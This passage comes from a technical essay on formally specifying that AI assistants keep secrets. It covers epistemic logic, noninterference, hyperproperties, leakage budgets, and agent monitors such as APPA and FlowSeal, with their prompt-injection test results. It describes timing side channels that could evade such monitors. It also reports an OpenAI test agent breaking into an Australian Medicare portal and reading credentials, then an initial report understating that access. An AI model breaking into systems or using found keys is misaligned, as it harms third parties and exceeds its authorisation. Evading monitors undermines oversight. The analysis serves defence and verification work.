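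*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) studies how people give up a belief without adopting the opposite one. Standard dynamic epistemic logic can't represent this, because it only deletes possibilities. In one of the paper's examples, Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob, whom she trusts, tells her that it was open. Deleting every possibility that conflicts with what Bob said leaves her with none. Formally, she then believes everything, including that the door was both open and closed.

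A common solution is to rank possibilities by how plausible they are, so that Bob's statement changes their order instead of deleting them. Belardinelli and Zhang argue that this still can't represent a case where Bob says only that the door might be open, and Alice stops believing that it was locked without forming a new belief. In their logic, if Alice had ruled out the door being open, a hedged announcement like Bob's adds possibilities in which it is open. Otherwise, the announcement changes nothing.

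After leaking the bid, an assistant could make such an announcement by telling the rival that the price on the page might be wrong. In the logic, the listener takes this warning seriously, but a real rival might not. Even a rival that became unsure would probably still use the price when preparing its own bid. If the price was correct, the assistant would also be misleading the rival to protect its owner, which is a new epistemic side effect.

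A world model should therefore not treat forgetting as an event that can reverse a disclosure unless there is evidence of how often observers forget. Even then, the model would have to allow for observers who wrote the secret down or told someone else.

### The cost of checking

Adding knowledge to a specification can make it much harder to check. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, compares two languages for stating requirements. Linear temporal logic describes how events follow one another in time, and a computer can check its formulas with memory that grows only polynomially. The second language adds knowledge with perfect recall. Checking its formulas is in general non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound the computing resources required.

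The verifier has to keep track of which states the observer considers possible. A system with five states has 2^5 = 32 sets of states. To check what one observer knows about another's knowledge, the usual methods have to build sets of those sets. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, give the resulting size as at least 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Repeating the step once more would produce a number with more than a billion digits.

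Cohen and Lomuscio found better methods for checking specifications about knowledge and past events. If a specification requires only that observers know things, the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the system, however many levels of knowledge the specification mentions. If it requires only that observers consider things possible, the time grows exponentially. Secrecy falls into the second group, because "the rival doesn't know that the bid is £2 million" means that the rival considers some other bid possible. Secrecy therefore takes longer to check than a requirement that the nurse know about the alarm.

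No general method can check some kinds of requirement. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) cites a proof that, if observers have perfect recall, no algorithm can check every formula in a language with common knowledge and the word "until". *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) proves a similar result for formulas that combine knowledge, time and probability. With perfect recall, checking these formulas becomes undecidable once they can refer to an unlimited future. The decidable cases cover only formulas that refer to a limited number of steps ahead. This is a reason to give requirements a deadline, for example by requiring that a bid stay secret until a tender closes.

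Perfect recall accounts for much of the computation. Liang and Wáng's agents don't keep track of a history, and a computer can check in polynomial time what they know after gaining or losing particular skills. When observers do remember, the designer can reduce the computation most by limiting the number of levels of knowledge in a specification. A rule that keeps the bid from outsiders needs only one level, even if they pool what they know. A rule against the announcement at the staff meeting needs at least two, because it concerns what the employees know about one another's knowledge.

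## Specifying that a secret must not leak

A rule that outsiders must not know the building firm's bid still lets the assistant reveal a lot about it. If the assistant lets a rival narrow the bid to two possible amounts, the rival doesn't know the bid, so the assistant has kept the rule. Noninterference is stricter, requiring that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret at all.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for systems that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To test this, take any sequence of commands w, and delete every command that came from the first group, G. Then G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

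view(u, w) = view(u, w without G's commands)

where view(u, w) is the output that u gets after the commands in w. In one of their examples, a file doesn't exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete the file don't interfere with u, the system will always tell u that there is no such file, whatever the other users have done with it.

The same idea applies to a secret that an assistant holds. If two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, an observer must see the same thing in both.

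### Why no single run reveals a leak

Suppose the firm wants to hide whether it is bidding for a contract. A rival asks the assistant whether the director is free on Thursday. Here are two short programs that could answer.

| | Reply if the firm is bidding | Reply if the firm isn't bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | no |

If the firm is bidding, both programs reply "no" without mentioning the bid, and complete recordings of the two runs would be identical. But a rival that knows how program 1 works can use its "no" to rule out every run in which the firm isn't bidding. The same reply from program 2 doesn't let a rival rule out any runs. This difference comes from the second column, which describes a run that didn't happen.

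Reading an assistant's transcripts therefore can't establish that it keeps a secret. Even a transcript that contains the correct price doesn't prove a leak by this standard, because a program that always prints "£2 million" would print it whatever the firm had bid.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this kind their name. A hyperproperty is a property of a set of runs, so a verifier can't tell whether it holds by examining a single run. Noninterference is one example, and a limit on a service's mean response time over all its runs is another, since one slow run doesn't break the limit if enough others are fast. Many other requirements apply to each run separately. If a system may not write to the network after reading a file, a verifier can check the runs one at a time, and one bad run is enough to establish a violation.

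### Running two copies side by side

A verifier can often turn noninterference into an ordinary requirement by checking two copies of the system together. Both copies receive the same public inputs but hold different secrets. The pair is treated as one system, and each of its states combines a state from each copy. The requirement is that both copies always show the observer the same output. If one copy of program 1 is bidding and the other isn't, one answers "no" to the rival's question and the other answers "yes", so the check fails. Program 2 passes because its two copies always give the same answer.

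Comparing pairs of runs can take much less computation than tracking everything an observer considers possible. A system with 100 states has 10,000 pairs of states, but 2^100 sets of states. Less computation is needed because the requirement is stricter. The observer must see the same output in every pair of runs with the same public inputs, whereas secrecy in the earlier sense needs only one other run that looks the same and has a different secret.

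Verifying some requirements takes more than two copies of the system. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, which together are enough to reconstruct it. The system must not output all k shares, even over several runs. Proving a violation can take k runs, so the verifier needs k copies. If the rule must hold for every k, no fixed number of copies is enough.

Clarkson and Schneider's classification also applies to a post that the assistant later deletes. In computer science, a violation of a safety property shows up after a finite time, and no later event can remedy it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this definition to sets of runs. For the two-copy check, the violation is a pair of runs whose outputs have already differed. Deleting the post can't remove that difference, so the leaked bid still violates the requirement, as long as the designer has listed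 the page among the things a rival can see.

Standard languages for stating requirements, such as linear temporal logic, refer to one run at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) propose HyperLTL, in which a formula can refer to several runs at once. A formula can therefore express noninterference, which requires that any two runs with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs. A model checker can automatically test whether a system satisfies such a formula.

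Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs with the same secret may therefore produce different replies, so a check that compares exact outputs would reject a harmless assistant. A check could instead compare only which outputs are possible, but Clarkson and Schneider show the weakness of this with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without any rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system passes. But a programmer could implement this design as a system that always outputs the secret bit, so a proof about the design would not carry over to the finished product. A system that outputs the secret bit 98 per cent of the time would also pass, so for random systems it is safer to require that each output has the same probability whatever the secret is.

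### Why a reward function usually can't say this

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety specification to include hyperproperties, and note that reward functions typically can't express them. The rival's question shows why. A reward function gives each run a score, and training favours the program with the highest average score. Suppose the firm is as likely to be bidding as not. Two possible programs keep the secret, by always replying "no" or always replying "yes". Two others leak it, because one replies "yes" when the firm is bidding and "no" when it isn't, and the other does the reverse.

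The two safe programs and the two leaky programs produce the same four runs, paired differently. Whatever score the designer gives each run, the two pairs of programs have equal total scores, so the safe programs can't both score higher than both leaky ones. If the designer rewards each "no" reply, the safe program that always replies "no" scores best, but the other safe program scores lower than either leaky one, because the reward is for a particular answer instead of secrecy. To reward secrecy, the designer would need a score that depends on several runs together.

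### Authorised release

Strict noninterference rules out many useful systems. A login page has to accept the right PIN and reject the wrong ones, so its replies depend on the PIN. The building firm's assistant eventually has to send the bid to the client.

Designers had often handled such exceptions with "trusted processes", parts of a system that may break the security policy. Goguen and Meseguer considered this unnecessarily dangerous, and recommended stating precisely what each part may do and then verifying it. They list downgrading, which lowers the secrecy of a piece of information, among the policies their approach can describe. This kind of authorised release is now usually called declassification.

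Declassification reduces the number of pairs compared in the two-copy check. If the specification allows the login page to reveal whether a guess is right, the verifier compares two PINs only if the guess has the same result for both. For example, the guess 1000 is wrong for both 1234 and 9876, so the page must respond identically for both PINs. A page that adds "the first digit is correct" fails the check because it would show that message for 1234 but not for 9876.

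A description of what the system may release can permit answers that together reveal a secret. Suppose the firm lets its assistant give the average salary of any group of two or more employees. Someone asks for the average salary of all ten employees, which is £40,000, and then for the average of the nine employees other than Ann, which is £39,000. The total for ten is £400,000 and the total for nine is £351,000, so Ann earns £49,000, which the assistant was supposed to keep private. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not address inferences from authorised to unauthorised information.

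### How much a partial leak reveals

Once a specification permits some dependence on a secret, it needs a way to limit the amount. A common measure compares an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt before and after the release:

leak in bits = log₂(chance after / chance before)

Suppose an assistant reveals the first two digits of a randomly chosen four-digit PIN. The chance of guessing the PIN correctly rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This is a 100-fold increase, so the leak is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Repeating those two digits later leaks nothing more, but revealing the other two leaks the same amount again, for a total of about 13.3 bits, which is the whole PIN.

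The same disclosure can leak fewer bits and still leave the owner worse off. If an observer already knows that the PIN is a birthday, written as day and month, there are 366 possibilities. Learning the day leaves at most twelve, so the chance of a correct guess rises from 1 in 366 to about 1 in 12. This leaks only about 5 bits, but leaves the PIN far easier to guess than in the first case. A specification that limits the bits leaked should therefore also limit the final chance of a correct guess. To calculate either, the verifier must assume something about what observers believed beforehand.

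A fixed limit in bits also protects some secrets better than others. If the firm is equally likely to be bidding or not, one bit is enough to reveal which. One bit about a random four-digit PIN only doubles the chance of guessing it, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

### Budgets that only run down

The two questions about average salaries each looked harmless. Differential privacy, a standard method for releasing statistics about people, deals with this by adding random noise to every answer and keeping a running total of what the answers could reveal. The parameter ε limits how much one person's record can affect an answer. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers, a method M must satisfy

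P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

This also compares runs with different secrets. At ε = 0 the probabilities must be equal, as noninterference would require, and a larger ε lets them differ more.

At ε = 0.1, changing Ann's record can make any given answer at most about 1.105 times as likely. If someone knows everyone else's salary and thinks two figures for Ann's are equally likely, one answer can raise their confidence in either figure from 50 per cent to at most 52.5 per cent.

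Each further answer can multiply the ratio by another 1.105. After twenty answers with independent noise, the limit is (e^0.1)^20 = e^2.0, or about 7.4, and the same person could now be 88 per cent confident. Because the exponents add up, twenty queries at 0.1 use 2.0 of the privacy budget, a rule called basic composition. Finer accounting methods can give a smaller total for a long series of queries if the publisher accepts a small probability that the limit fails, but no later query lowers the total.

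The budget cannot be restored once it is used, because the people who received the answers still have them. If a firm resets its budget every January, its count leaves out what it released in earlier years.

Privacy budgets suit statistics about many people, where noise can hide each individual and leave the overall figure useful. They don't suit a single bid, because at a small ε any message about the price would have to be almost equally likely whatever the price was, and even the client would learn almost nothing from it.

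### Labels and logs for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads files and messages and acts through tools, such as by sending emails. Proving noninterference for the model itself is very hard because any word it writes may depend on any word in its context, the text it is working from. Designers can instead put a monitor between the model and its tools that treats everything the agent writes as possibly containing anything the agent has read.

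Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, built a monitor of this kind. It gives each piece of information a label with two parts, the set R of people who may read it and a level t of trust in its source. The agent has a label too, and each time it reads something, the monitor combines the two labels:

(R, t) combined with (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

When an agent reads two pieces of information, its label keeps only the people who may read both, along with the lower of the two trust levels. If the agent reads a file open only to human resources and another open only to finance, it may afterwards write only to people who belong to both departments. Each change makes the label stricter, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the number of changes is limited. With 50 possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is 51.

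The monitor also keeps a log of committed effects, such as emails the agent has sent, and never removes an entry. In one test scenario, the agent has to record a legal clearance before it emails contract terms to a client. If it has not done so, it can record the clearance and try again. In another scenario, the agent may email a release code only once. After it has sent the code, nothing it does can make a second email comply with that rule, so sending one requires a waiver from someone authorized to grant it.

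The monitor has to check an action against the label the agent would have afterwards. One tool in the tests reads a confidential financial file and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single step. The agent has read nothing confidential beforehand, so a check on its current label would allow the email. APPA first adds the label that the tool declares for the file, and so blocks the action before the tool reads or sends anything. When an action is allowed, APPA also checks what the tool returns before the agent sees it.

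An agent soon becomes useless if its label can only become more restrictive. After reading one personnel file in the morning, it can't send an unrelated company newsletter in the afternoon. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more information never removes this block. An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can approve one exact action without loosening the agent's label. A registered tool can also remove the sensitive parts of a document and give the result a new label.

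The agent can avoid the problem by letting a temporary copy of itself read the file. The copy returns an answer in a format fixed in advance, such as yes or no, a number within a range, or an item from a list. The monitor then discards the copy's text, though any effects the copy has committed stay in the log. A designer can easily discard a copy that has read a price, but can't make a rival forget it. An answer in a fixed format can still do harm, since a number from 0 to 9,999 can hold an entire four-digit PIN. Kravchenko and colleagues accept that such answers can carry information, and let each deployment's rules determine who may read them.

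The paper proves that even if an attacker controls everything the model reads, the agent can't make a release that fails the label check unless some authority has the power to approve it. The paper describes this as a guarantee of authorised and audited release, not general noninterference. The guarantee assumes that the tools' declarations are accurate and that the monitor's code is correct. If a tool sends an email but reports an unclear result, the log won't record the email, and the agent may send it again.

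Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system on two sets of office tasks with three language models. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with the monitor in place. The agents completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, the task set and the prompt. On a set of 20 corporate scenarios of the researchers' own design, agents with permissive policies completed slightly more tasks (90 to 92.5 per cent), but 30 to 39.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Task completion depended heavily on the ways of clearing a block. With one model, it fell to 56.5 per cent without temporary copies and to 35 per cent without suggested remedies.

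No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs, but the runs repeat only 44 different tasks. The tests therefore can't support a figure as precise as the one that 1,320 independent runs would give, which is a true success rate below about 0.23 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The researchers also tested two configurations of FIDES, a 2025 system that tracks similar labels. In the corporate scenarios, its agents completed 36 to 46 per cent of the tasks, and 26 to 35 per cent of attacks succeeded. This is only weak evidence that APPA has the better design, because the FIDES policies in the test omitted some of the rules that the scenarios check, such as sending a message exactly once. On the other task set, with one model, the simpler FIDES configuration completed 72.5 per cent of tasks and APPA completed 64.2 per cent. However, when the prompt encouraged that model to follow instructions hidden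 in documents, 30 per cent of attacks succeeded against the FIDES configuration and none succeeded against APPA.

A monitor can also protect an assistant from people who try to talk it into revealing someone's private data. Many defences tell the model to recognise private information and ask for consent. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, object that the model bases this judgement on a conversation the attacker helps to write. Their system, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records by origin and owner, and checks every attempt to write or share something. To check whether a message reveals a protected record, it uses a language model that sees the records and the proposed message but not the conversation.

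In tests with eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the protected items. With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best of the five other defences. Because FlowSeal compares content, it can approve a harmless message from an assistant that has read a secret, which a check on labels alone would block. But the comparison depends on a model's judgement, and Shim and colleagues' proof about the flow of labels can't guarantee that this judgement is right.

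### What observers can learn in other ways

Both monitors check what an agent writes and which tools it uses, but an observer can also learn from other things. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude hidden signals in timing from their guarantee, and Shim and colleagues exclude side channels such as network traffic analysis. An agent that sends each reply either at once or after a pause can transmit a four-digit PIN in fourteen replies, because fourteen such choices allow 2^14 = 16,384 patterns and there are only 10,000 possible PINs.

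Whether a program finishes can also reveal a secret. Clarkson and Schneider discuss one definition of secure information flow that compares two runs only until one of them stops. Under that definition, an assistant could stop responding whenever the bid was above £2 million and still pass. A monitor can similarly leak a secret by blocking a message. If an agent opens the bid file only when there is a bid, and the monitor then blocks its usual evening message to a supplier, the supplier can infer from the missing message that there is a bid.

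People can also infer secrets from ordinary behaviour. Shim and colleagues cite research in which web agents disclosed facts through clicks, scrolling and navigation rather than by stating them. An assistant that looks up visitor parking at a cancer clinic may reveal something about its user's family even if it never types a name. A monitor can check only the actions that pass through it, so it would miss an agent that got around its restrictions, as OpenAI's internal model did when it submitted results to a public GitHub repository.

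The rival's question about Thursday could get past a label check as well. If the assistant looks in the bid file before it replies, the monitor will treat its reply as confidential. But suppose the director has already marked Thursday as busy in her diary because she will be working on the bid. The firm has labelled the diary as public. The assistant reads only the diary and truthfully replies "no", and the monitor does not flag the reply.

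Noninterference can cover these cases if the model includes them. Goguen and Meseguer assume that a user's view contains everything the system gives that user, and they don't try to describe what people learn outside the system. A designer can add the time of each reply to the view. Two copies with different secrets must then reply at the same moment, and the simplest way to do that is to make every reply as slow as the slowest. For the diary, the world model would have to include the director's reason for being busy. The assistant would then have to give the rival the same answer whether the director is busy or free.

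## What can be recovered after a secret has leaked

A firm that finds its front door code on a public web page will usually change the code before dealing with the page. It can also try to remove copies or stop people from using what they have learned. None of these measures makes a reader forget, and some secrets can't be changed.

### Replacing passwords and keys

Changing a leaked password or key works because "this is the current key" can stop being true. Replacing keys on a schedule works even when nobody has noticed the leak. If a key lasts for a time T, and an undetected leak is equally likely to happen at any moment in that time, a thief can use the key for T/2 on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key.

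A short key lifetime helps less the faster the thief acts. If a key lasts for a time T and the thief first tries it after a shorter delay d, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/T. A thief who waits 45 minutes has a 25 per cent chance with a one-hour key, and is almost certain to succeed with a 90-day key. A program that tries the key within a minute succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time even with the one-hour key. The thief keeps whatever the program copies, and the program may be able to create a new account that still works after the key expires.

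The owner also has to replace the key everywhere. Developers often run test versions of a website alongside the public one, and an automated build can put the same key into all of them. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) recommends replacing exposed keys in every version at once, since a thief who took the key from a test site could otherwise keep using it there. Replacing a key doesn't show whether anyone has abused it.

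Replacing a leaked secret may require work from other people. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) recounts that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, once published a private key that identified its servers, and replaced it to prevent abuse. Users whose computers had stored the matching public key then had to accept a new one.

### How long leaked keys keep working

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys and found 1,748 that still worked, for 14 services including cloud storage and payments. The 119 GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One key alone gave access to 3,496 repositories.

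The researchers traced each key back through archived copies of the web and found that the keys had been public for 12 months on average and 60 months at most. The average isn't an estimate of how long a typical leaked key works, because the sample contains only keys that still worked when tested. It leaves out keys that owners replaced quickly, and a search at one moment is more likely to catch a long exposure than a short one. The exposures in the sample also hadn't ended yet.

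Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners, advising them to remove the key from the website and to revoke it so that the service would reject it. They counted the keys again after two weeks and after almost six months.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still on a website | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys still working | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The first count is higher partly because some services probably blocked the researchers' tests of whether keys worked. In two weeks, the number of keys on websites fell by 50 per cent, but the number of working keys fell by only 26 per cent. The study had no comparison group of owners who were not emailed, but when owners received no warning, only about 10 per cent of keys disappeared in the first month.

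Many owners had therefore removed the key from the page but left it valid. Demir and colleagues point out that anyone can still take such a key from a cached or archived copy. They suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, while others had stopped using the key or used it for so many purposes that replacing it would be difficult. By day 172 owners had revoked 44 per cent of the working keys, but more keys were back on websites than on day 14, probably because developers had accidentally exposed them again.

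### Conversations that become private again

Messaging apps can replace keys automatically, many times in one conversation. Suppose a thief copies everything on Alice's phone, including the keys to her conversation with Bob, and then loses access to the phone. A messaging protocol has post-compromise security if Alice and Bob's later messages become secret again. Signal's protocol does this by mixing new secret numbers into the keys as Alice and Bob reply to each other.

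The mixing relies on a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. Alice secretly picks 6 and sends Bob the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15, which is 19. Alice then works out the remainder of 19^6 and Bob the remainder of 8^15, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 19. With numbers of realistic size, no known method lets an ordinary computer work out the shared number from these in any useful time. The protocol combines the shared number with the old key:

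new key = H(old key, shared number)

Nobody can practically learn anything about the inputs of the function H from its output. With the old key and Alice's current secret number, the thief can still read Bob's next reply. When Alice answers, her phone picks a new secret number that the thief doesn't have, so the thief can't compute the keys from then on.

Recovery fails if the thief still has access to the phone, because the thief can copy each new number too. It can also fail if the thief immediately uses the stolen keys to pose as Alice and send Bob numbers the thief has chosen. Recovery protects only later messages, since the thief keeps anything already read.

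An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages that she can't yet read. If she later steals the key or finds a faster way to do the mathematics, she can read the recording. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem. Signal began adding methods designed to resist quantum computers in 2023, but these don't protect conversations recorded earlier. The encryption has to hold for as long as the secret matters, which may be a few weeks for a tender price and fifty years for a diagnosis.

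### Removing copies

Nobody can prove that ordinary data has been deleted. The rival that read the building firm's bid might agree to delete it, and send back a signed statement and a recording of the deletion. But a rival that had made a second copy beforehand could send the same ones, so the firm doesn't know that the bid is gone. Inspecting the rival's computers wouldn't rule out a copy elsewhere. If the firm had sent the file encrypted, it could ask the rival to destroy only the short key, but the rival could have copied that too.

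Quantum information is an exception in principle, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In a scheme called certified deletion, the sender stores each bit in a photon, using one of two encodings. Measuring a photon in the way that suits one encoding destroys any bit stored in the other. Photons in the first encoding, at positions the sender keeps secret, hold the bits needed to unlock a message. The rest hold random check bits in the second encoding.

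To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the way that suits the second encoding and reports the results, which the sender compares with the check bits. Measuring the photons this way destroys the bits that would have unlocked the message. If the recipient tries to keep those bits by measuring the other way, she also spoils check bits, because she doesn't know which photons hold which. She then has to guess the check bits she spoiled. If she spoils 20, her chance of guessing them all is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After an honest deletion, she can't read the message even if she later gets the sender's decryption key.

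The deletion has to come before she gets that key. Once she has read the message she can write it down, and testing the photons wouldn't reveal her notes. Certified deletion therefore can't help with a bid that a rival has already read. It might let a firm take back an unopened bid from a storage company, if the company had equipment that could preserve quantum states for long enough.

People usually remove copies by asking whoever holds them to delete them. In the United States, a copyright owner can send a website's host a takedown notice, and the host avoids liability by removing the material promptly. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data in some circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. An organisation that has made the data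 public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold it about the request.

This right, often called the right to be forgotten, can apply to search engine links to a page but not to the page itself. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice sided with a Spanish man who wanted Google searches for his name to stop listing 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property for debt. The newspaper could keep the notices online. In 2019 the same court held that EU law doesn't require Google to remove such links worldwide.

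Making a page harder to find protects the secret from people who haven't read it yet. If removing the search links lowers a rival's chance of finding the firm's bid in each step from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that the rival still hasn't read it after twenty steps rises from 12 to 82 per cent.

A request for removal can also attract readers. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house, one of about 12,000 pictures in an online survey of the Californian coast. Before the lawsuit, the photograph had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. The next month, more than 420,000 people visited the site. In 2007 the organisation that licensed the copy protection on HD DVD films demanded that websites delete a leaked key. Users reposted it in protest, and within days it was on hundreds of thousands of pages. The organisation changed the key for new discs, but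 the old one still unlocked discs already sold.

These cases are famous because the attempts failed, while successful removals attract no attention, so the cases don't show how often removal backfires. But people who receive a removal demand also learn from it that the material is genuine. If an assistant leaks a price and then asks a website to delete "our confidential bid", anyone who reads the request and had taken the number for a guess learns that it is real. A world model that represents takedown requests only as a way of removing copies would omit this second disclosure.

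### Restricting what people may do with a secret

A court can order someone not to use or repeat what they have learned, though it can't make them forget it. English law protects confidential information that someone received under a duty to keep it confidential. That duty can arise from a contract or from the circumstances. If a former employee takes the building firm's price to a rival, a court may bar the rival from exploiting it for as long as it gives the rival an unfair head start. The firm then has to show that the rival used the price, which is difficult when the only sign is a slightly lower bid.

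The duty of confidence usually loses its force once the information is public, but courts have disagreed about when that happens. The British government tried to suppress *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Courts temporarily barred The Guardian and The Observer from printing his allegations. The book then went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and travellers brought copies back to Britain. Later that month the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, kept the temporary bans by three votes to two.

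In October 1988 the Lords refused to make the bans permanent, because publication abroad had already destroyed the secrecy that an injunction would protect. They still ordered The Sunday Times to hand over the profits from an extract it had printed shortly before the American publication. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held that the temporary bans were justified at first but violated the newspapers' freedom of expression once the book was out in America.

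British courts have treated private life differently. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court upheld an injunction that stopped the English press from naming a celebrity in a story about his sex life. Newspapers in America and Scotland had already named him, and his name was easy to find online. The majority held that wide coverage in England would still be a new intrusion on him and his children, even if many readers already knew who he was.

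The two approaches require different variables in a world model. For the contents of *Spycatcher*, it might be enough to record whether the information is public, because once it is, another report does little more harm. The model would have to record more for the celebrity, including who knows his secret and how often others bring it up, because each new publication can hurt him again.

### Secrets that nobody can replace

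In December 2025, hackers broke into Manage My Health, a New Zealand website where patients see their medical records, and compromised more than 400,000 documents, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach*. The company can issue new passwords, but it can't change a patient's medical history. An employer or relative who reads that a patient had a certain illness in 2019 will be able to use that fact for the rest of the patient's life.

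For such secrets, restricting use can matter more than removing copies. A 2008 United States law forbids health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic information against them. The law removes some of the harm of a leak without making the information secret again, but it doesn't cover life insurance.

People whose fingerprints or other biometric data leak can switch to another way of logging in, but they can't change the traits the data records. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that attackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. A system can stop accepting fingerprints, or ask for a password as well. Some systems store only a scrambled version of each print, and can scramble it differently if the stored version leaks. But if the print itself leaks, its owner has at most nine other fingers to use, and the stolen print can still identify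 her.

A specification for an AI system could therefore allow a higher probability of disclosure for some secrets than for others. It may allow a higher probability for a temporary key that its owner can cancel in a minute than for a medical record, even if the key could do more damage while it works. This makes sense only if someone will notice the leak and cancel the key in time.

### The Medicare portal

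In 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and almost three months passed before the first repairs. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and read internal files.

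Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
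| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Repairs are under way | 87 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed earlier training runs, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI sent its email 29 days after finding the intrusion, to an address for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after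 the email, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

The portal held statistics about groups of patients, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached individual records. Much of what the agent exposed could therefore be replaced. But the email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company now said the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". For 18 days, anyone relying on the email had no reason to replace those credentials.

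If the credentials had been set to expire on a fixed schedule, they would have stopped working even without the email. With expiry every 90 days, and an intrusion at a random point in that period, there was a 92 per cent chance that they would have expired before OpenAI wrote to the agency. OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key at another site, belonging to Victoria's health department, and used it to retrieve survey statistics. Agents can find keys on the open web, as Demir and colleagues did, but unlike the researchers they may also use them.

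OpenAI presumably kept records of the run, since it offered the agency evidence of what the model had done. Investigators needed those records, and deleting them early to remove the copies would have made it harder to establish which files and credentials the agent had seen.

In November the government accepted the recommendations of a review of the case. Albanese said these included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by AI companies, as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review only asks officials to consider reporting within a time limit and creates no duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). A reporting duty could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI noticing the breach and the agency learning of it, but not the 54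 days before OpenAI noticed. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours, as Infobae reported.

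## Published hazardous knowledge

When a household assistant works out how to open a common make of lock and posts the method on a forum, it tells an unknown number of strangers how to open those locks, and the harm depends on what they can now do. The owner of a leaked key can replace it, and a court can forbid a known rival to use a leaked price, but neither remedy helps here.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A leaked secret can also fit this definition, but the checks designed for secrets work badly on a published method. The rule for the building firm's bid could name the observers and a period by barring anyone outside the firm from seeing the bid until the tender closes. For the lock, the observers are anyone who might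 ever read the post, and the period lasts as long as people have those locks.

Noninterference doesn't help either, because it compares runs in which the secret differs, and the way to open the lock is the same in every run. If the assistant worked out the method from public facts, the formal definition of knowledge treats everyone who has read those facts as already knowing the method, because a perfect reasoner would have worked it out. But the post does change what readers can do, so the world model has to represent their abilities.

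### What a disclosure adds

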